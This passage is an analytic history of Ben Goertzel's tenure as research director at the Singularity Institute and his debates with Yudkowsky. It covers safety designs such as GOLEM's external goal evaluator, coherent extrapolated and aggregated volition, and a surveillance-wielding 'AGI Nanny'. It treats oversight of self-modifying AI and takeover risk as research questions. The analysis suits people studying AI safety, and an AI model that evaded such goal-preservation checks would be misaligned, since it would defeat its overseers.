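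Finally, Goertzel strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He cited neuroscience and his own design work but had no proof of this either. Unpredictable behavior does not rule out every guarantee. For example, a programmer may be unable to predict a chess program's moves and still prove that it will never play an illegal one.

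In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that they would love to be proven wrong about guaranteed Friendliness. Meanwhile, they aimed for AIs that were "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". A 75% chance of Friendliness would arguably meet that standard, but 75% is very low if failure could mean extinction.

### GOLEM

Goertzel nevertheless worked on the theoretical problem himself. In August 2008, while he was Director of Research, he announced some notes on goal drift, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), and admitted that they did not solve the problem. By October 2010 he had a design called GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture). *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents it as a structure that can be wrapped around many different AGI systems.

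A blog post from March 2010, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), describes what was probably an early version. Its title comes from a Chinese friend of Goertzel's, who joked that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals. The design works roughly as follows:

1. A Searcher looks for new programs that could control the AGI.
2. A Predictor estimates which futures each program would lead to.
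3. A Goal Evaluator outside the AGI scores how well each future fulfills the original goal.
4. A fixed Metaprogram picks the program with the best expected score.

The Metaprogram also looks for better Searchers and Predictors. A hard-wired Tester checks each new Predictor by measuring how well it would have predicted past events. The AGI can therefore replace most of its own machinery and become much more intelligent, while the parts that measure its success stay the same. Its goal includes keeping this arrangement.

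Goertzel conjectured that such an AGI would provably keep its goal, as long as the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof before more practical matters distracted him, and the 2014 paper offers "an informal but careful argument" instead. GOLEM would also run far too slowly to be practical, since it has to search through possible programs and predict the consequences of each. Goertzel still considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public.

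Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption that the Goal Evaluator works. Goertzel recognized this and wrote that the really hard problem was updating goals as the world changes while preserving their spirit. The Predictor has a similar weakness, because a good record on the past may not carry over to a world that a superintelligence has transformed.

### Extrapolated and aggregated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) as the AI's goal. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agree. In a simple case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is to get box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred.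 Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, the young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

Goertzel changed the example from a murder to a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie because she unconsciously reminds him of his mother, and a wiser Fred would be disgusted by this. Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of an AI that overruled them on such grounds. He also thought Fred might develop into many different people, and that the AI's answer could depend on how it averaged them.

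*Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) sets out his alternative, which starts from the goals and beliefs that people already have. The method, called CAV, looks for a single set that is logically consistent, compact, close on average to the sets people hold, and backed by evidence. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts, so different groups could get different answers. Goertzel thought researchers could already test a simple version on OpenCog agents. His experiments with PLN had also made him wary of step-by-step extrapolation. When he repaired inconsistent beliefs one at a time, he sometimes ended up very far from the original beliefs, even though a consistent set existed nearby.

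A reader quoted in *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that CAV would include people's wishes to kill outsiders. Goertzel and Pitt later explained that CAV would drop, for example, a man's wish to kill all Martians, because it is presumably uncommon. That would not protect a minority that most people hate, unless the hatred conflicted with the evidence or with people's other goals. CEV deals with hatred better in principle, but nobody knew how to compute it. Goertzel did not think CAV was provably Friendly, and he doubted that CEV was. In 2012 he and Pitt renamed their version Coherent Blended Volition because readers kept mistaking it for a simple average.

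### Toddlers, helpers and a Nanny

In October 2010 Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers first. Researchers would study the ethics of these early systems as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build an AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He had been thinking along these lines while still Director of Research. The full title of his 2009 Summit talk, as The New Atlantis recorded it, included "Virtual Pets, Robot Children, Artificial Bioscientists, and Beyond".

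In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) described an AI perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, help abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of humans would oppose.

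Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, according to the wiki article *Nanny AI*. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. He was right that a Nanny would not need to keep its goals through radical self-improvement, which makes its task easier in one respect. But it would still need the right goals, and a mistake in them would affect everyone for up to two centuries. Goertzel conceded that this was a tough problem "without a perfect solution".

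Another weak point was that Goertzel had no convincing way to make humanity stop developing AGI, even if his experiments showed when it should. In 2012 he and Pitt argued that a government ban on AGI would fail, because nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI before a breakthrough made AGI's benefits obvious, and some countries would carry on regardless afterwards. If they were right, a pause was hardly a real option. Goertzel also acknowledged that one party might install a Nanny without asking anyone else.

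### What became of the two programs

MIRI announced in April 2013 that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, according to Timelines. It had held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection the previous November. Not everyone at MIRI favored proofs above all. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey Sotala worked on while at MIRI, rated human-like architectures and AIs that learn human values as the most promising long-term approaches. Both are close to what Goertzel wanted. By 2024 MIRI was campaigning for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. This was consistent with its old position that a safe design should come before such systems were built, since nobody had a safe design.

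Other researchers revived the idea of proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that a human write a specification and a powerful AI produce a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. In May 2024 Goertzel responded to a different proposal, *Toward Guaranteed Safe AI*, with the post *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. By 2026 he thought language models were already fairly good at helping to write formal proofs. He told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that the bottleneck was the lack of a workable formal model of the human world.

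Goertzel also returned to the mathematics of goal drift in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), where he looked for ways to let an AGI improve itself while keeping its goals stable or changing them only moderately. He told Shapira he had convinced himself that a well-designed, beneficial superintelligence would probably keep its goals, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not show the same for an AGI barely at human level. This gap matters because he considers the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous.

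Goertzel's current AGI framework, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and program evolution. His team has also built OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that adds an AtomSpace memory to a language model and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstands its users badly, and it occasionally disables itself with a faulty rewrite, so it now tests changes on a clone first. His 2010 plan was meant to produce this kind of lesson, but a crash on a clone is much easier to catch than a goal that causes trouble only later.

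Most of the early systems that safety researchers study are large language models. Goertzel wrote in 2025 that scaling them up would not produce AGI, and he told Shapira that they have poor memory, a weak grasp of reality and little creativity. The claim about creativity is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview that they can do mathematics and work out new physics theories. His 2025 claim was about scaling alone, and today's agents also use tools and external memory, so these abilities do not quite refute it. But these abilities do make language models a much more serious test of his experimental approach than robot butlers would have been.

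## What each side later said about the post and why it ended

In December 2008, while Goertzel still held the post, Yudkowsky complained that the institute kept doing things that were supposed to make it more credible, and that "when we actually do it, nothing much changes". As examples, he said the institute had taken on OpenCog because some people would not support an organization that didn't develop code, and had made "Professor Ben Goertzel" its Director of Research because others objected that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials. A reader later quoted the passage under Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Advice for AI makers* (2010) and took it to imply that the appointment had at least a little to do with status.

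This reading is fair, and the reader was right to word it cautiously. Yudkowsky was complaining about critics who remained unimpressed, and he did not say that credibility was the only reason for the appointment. Besides having a doctorate, Goertzel had led research at a large AI company, and the institute had just adopted the aim of fostering a research community around AGI.

### "Mostly harmless"

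Armstrong's post, dated January 14, 2010, asked for advice on behalf of someone who was going to try to build an AI anyway. In the comments, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, wrote that he had always been puzzled that the institute had hired Goertzel as its research director. He had read an article in which Goertzel described Webmind's AGI as almost complete when the money ran out, and was not aware that Goertzel had since had "an Eliezer-style mind-change". Dai had also learned that Goertzel was helping a friend, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, build an AI at Xiamen University with a Chinese government grant. He asked how the institute could persuade anyone to give up building an AGI while its research director was helping the Chinese government build one.

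Dai had asked a similar question before, and nobody at the institute had answered it. He guessed that the appointment was a compromise after an internal power struggle and that its terms included keeping the details secret, but no other account supports this guess.

This time Yudkowsky replied, "Ben and I are both convinced the other is mostly harmless." When Dai brought up the Chinese grant again, Yudkowsky answered that de Garis was about two orders of magnitude more harmless than Goertzel. Dai then worried that the title would help Goertzel find money for other AGI builders. Yudkowsky thought the reverse far more likely. A commenter called wedrifid took this to mean that a position at the institute might make it harder for Goertzel to fund dangerous projects. When wedrifid also asked how much of Goertzel's harmlessness came from a roughly sane way of thinking and how much from perceived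 impotence, Yudkowsky answered, "Wholly perceived impotence."

This fits his January 2005 remark that everyone would die if Novamente ever reached its goal. Five years later, he evidently did not expect Goertzel to reach it. His answer explains why he could tolerate Goertzel as research director, but not why the institute wanted him.

Wedrifid objected that calling an outsider harmless because he will probably fail is very different from calling a research director harmless when he is trying to build an AI that could kill everyone. Wedrifid also asked why the institute wasn't an existential risk itself if it recruited so carelessly. Alexander Kruel, another LessWrong commenter, later asked what it revealed about the institute if Goertzel really was that impotent. Both objections have force if Goertzel directed the institute's research, but much less if his title was mostly nominal.

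He probably still held the title in early 2010, a few months after his talk at the New York Summit. In the same exchange, Dai referred to him as the current research director and Yudkowsky did not correct him.

### Goertzel's account in October 2010

In his post about the Scary Idea, Goertzel wrote that he took the title when the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". He said other people directed the rest, which was fine with him. They occasionally discussed working in a more unified way, but nothing came of it. He thought all this was ordinary for a small organization that resembled a start-up.

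This is a much smaller job than the one in the biography on the Lifeboat Foundation page, which has him overseeing the direction of the whole research division. Goertzel was probably describing the work he actually did, while the biography gave the official job description. He had some reason to play down his role, since he was criticizing the institute's researchers in the same piece and would not have wanted to answer for their work. But nobody from the institute seems to have described his role as larger, and the institute's other known research in 2009 was on subjects far from his own, such as arms control and forecasting.

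His account also suggests that the title came with the funding for OpenCog. This is consistent with the usual chronology, in which he became director in 2007 and OpenCog began in 2008, because the institute was already paying OpenCog developers in January 2008 and could have agreed on the funding and the title together late in 2007. LessWrong's wiki entry on Goertzel states only that he held the title in 2008, while the institute and Novamente funded the project.

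Goertzel wrote that OpenCog fell outside the institute's focus after Vassar replaced Emerson, which left him with no research there to direct. He described giving up the title as his own decision and did not complain about it. He wrote that the institute had been "quite good to me, overall", that he had enjoyed every Singularity Summit, and that he liked working with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organization that Goertzel chaired. He was still an adviser to the institute, "which is going great".

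Goertzel was also about to tell his readers that the institute's central belief would be harmful if more people accepted it. He was glad that only a rather small group of futurists did. Yudkowsky had apparently described Goertzel's opinion of him correctly in January. Each man thought the other's ideas were dangerous and didn't expect him to have much success with them.

### The salary and Emerson's "mistake"

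In about 2011, Kruel asked Goertzel which charity he would give $100,000 to, and reported in *Ben Goertzel on Charity* that Goertzel chose OpenCog. Kruel took the answer as evidence that some people saw better routes to a good outcome than the institute, and reminded readers that Goertzel had once worked there. A commenter replied that "worked for" was inaccurate because Goertzel had probably never been on the payroll, and added that he was still on the advisory board. Kruel accepted the correction.

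A commenter who spoke for the institute, calling it "us", was firmer in a LessWrong discussion that probably dates from 2012. The commenter thought it disingenuous to call Goertzel a former researcher there, and wrote that he had never received a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas. According to the commenter, the whole connection was that Emerson had once wanted the institute to pay for one of Goertzel's projects. When another reader pointed out that making him Director of Research was bound to confuse people, the reply attributed the title to "a mistake on Tyler Emerson's part".

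The claim that Goertzel had no salary is probably true. He did not claim to have had one, and he did not list the institute in the work history on his curriculum vitae. A reader who had downloaded the institute's 2008 tax return said it spent about $200,000 on employees that year, of which roughly $186,000 went to three people other than Goertzel. The remainder is too small for a research director's normal salary, though the $200,000 may not include contractors.

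But an unpaid director can still direct research. The institute paid developers to work on Goertzel's project, and its list of papers and talks for 2009 included one of his and gave his job title. "Former researcher" therefore seems reasonable, if rather generous given how little of the research he directed.

If the appointment was a mistake, it was also not Emerson's alone, because his colleagues went along with it. Emerson was executive director when Goertzel joined and may well have made the decision. But he left early in 2009, and Goertzel kept the title for at least eight more months, probably closer to a year. Vassar could have ended the arrangement at once. Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, had meanwhile cited the appointment in an argument as one of the things "we" had done to become more credible. None of these accounts comes from Emerson, who could best explain why the institute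 wanted Goertzel.

By 2012 some people at the institute apparently regretted the money as well. One of them said that improvements such as research papers and better management of staff and projects would have cost less than things the institute had already spent money on, including "funding Ben Goertzel's AGI research" and renting apartments for visiting fellows. This criticism is more about the institute's priorities than about Goertzel, but it treats OpenCog as an expense, whereas Goertzel remembered the institute's help as what got the project started.

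### How they got on

The commenter who denied the salary did not "particularly trust" Goertzel to argue fairly about the institute, and accused him of choosing which hostile letters to complain about on his blog in order to discredit an idea he disliked. Muehlhauser was far warmer. When he and Goertzel began their public dialogue in January 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that he was glad Goertzel had agreed to it and first listed beliefs they shared, including that involuntary death is bad. He introduced Goertzel as the chairman of Novamente and the founder of the AGI conference series, but did not mention that Goertzel had been the institute's research director.

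Goertzel seems to have remained an adviser throughout. A Brain Preservation Foundation biography lists him as an adviser to MIRI and its former Director of Research. The biography must date from 2013 or later because it uses the name MIRI. In 2020, Lex Fridman still mentioned the old position when he introduced Goertzel on his podcast, alongside OpenCog and Goertzel's work on the robot Sophia.

### Goertzel's account in October 2025

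Goertzel remembered the job differently in his response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that he had been "Head of Research" at "Eliezer's organization" in the early aughts, which gave him and Yudkowsky a chance to debate AGI more extensively and try to reconcile their views. They did so "not all that well", and his time there ended in "friendly, mutually respectful disagreement on many fundamentals". He did not mention OpenCog's funding, Emerson or Vassar, or the fact that other people had directed most of the research.

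Goertzel described the mood in which the job ended but gave no cause, and he did not quite say that he left because he and Yudkowsky could not agree. Disagreement alone would be a poor explanation anyway, because the two men had been arguing about safety since at least 2002, yet the institute appointed Goertzel in 2007. The more recent change was in the institute's leadership, which was new in 2009.

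The two accounts are compatible if the disagreement mattered indirectly. Under Emerson, the institute supported AGI research alongside work on safety, so it could fund OpenCog even though Yudkowsky thought its approach was wrong. Later it concentrated on the theory of safe AI, and OpenCog was at best a distraction to people who thought the theory had to come first. Goertzel did not explain in 2010 why the project had fallen outside the institute's focus, but this is the most likely reason.

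The 2010 account is still the better guide to what happened, because Goertzel wrote it within about a year of losing the institute's support for OpenCog and it agrees with the dates in independent sources. The 2025 account misdates his time in the job by several years, so its other details deserve some caution. His motives also differed. In 2010 he was an adviser who wanted to criticize one idea without attacking the whole institute. In 2025 he was answering a popular book, and having been head of research at its author's organization made him look like an insider who had heard the arguments and rejected them.

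"Mutually respectful" is probably too generous as well. Goertzel wrote respectfully about the institute in 2010, and in 2025 he had no doubt that Yudkowsky sincerely believed his message. Yudkowsky was civil, but he considered Goertzel safe only because he expected him to fail. By 2025, Goertzel no longer considered Yudkowsky harmless. He argued that fear of AGI could push its development underground or hand control to a small elite, and he now considered this a greater danger than someone building AGI.

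### Did Yudkowsky waver?

Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky of having "oscillated" for decades between two positions. One was that AGI is the most important thing on the planet and that only Yudkowsky could build it safely. The other was that anyone who builds it will kill everyone. He cited as evidence that Yudkowsky had urged caution on Webmind in 2000 while designing Flare.

Two paragraphs later, Goertzel wrote that the new book was "basically the same story he's been telling for 15-20-ish years now". If so, Yudkowsky had been consistent since sometime between 2005 and 2010, and any wavering must have come earlier.

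Yudkowsky's own account includes a single large change of mind, his realization by 2003 that a superintelligence might not follow human morality. Dai's phrase "Eliezer-style mind-change" indicates that LessWrong readers knew this story in 2010. The change did not turn him against building AGI. According to Timelines, he told the SL4 mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. In 2010, under Armstrong's post, he advised would-be AI makers to find some fellow geniuses and spend a decade or two solving Friendly AI. The mission statement MIRI adopted in 2013 still allowed it, "as necessary", to implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals, and the wording stayed the same through 2015.

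Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a Friendly AI soon, then wanted to solve the theory before anyone built one, and eventually called for a halt because nobody had solved it. He grew steadily more pessimistic about how hard the problem was, rather than going back and forth. The two positions Goertzel described are also compatible, since someone who believes that a carelessly built AGI will kill everyone has every reason to think that building a safe one is the most important job there is. The "only I" is harder to find in Yudkowsky's writing. In 2010 he advised recruiting other geniuses, although he clearly did not count many existing AGI builders among them.

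Later arguments may also have influenced Goertzel's memory of the Webmind visit. Yudkowsky was already writing about Friendly AI in 2000, so he could well have raised safety with the company. But if he had not yet fully accepted that a superintelligence might ignore human morality, he had less reason to want Webmind to stop than he would have had a few years later. As late as June 2001, he published *Creating Friendly AI* as background to a separate set of guidelines containing the institute's recommendations for developing a Friendly AI.

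The charge of inconsistency fits the institute of 2007 to 2009 better than it fits Yudkowsky. The institute warned about AGI built without a theory of safety while it funded a project to build one, and it gave that project's leader its highest research title. Dai complained about this in 2010, but Goertzel, who got the funding, did not.
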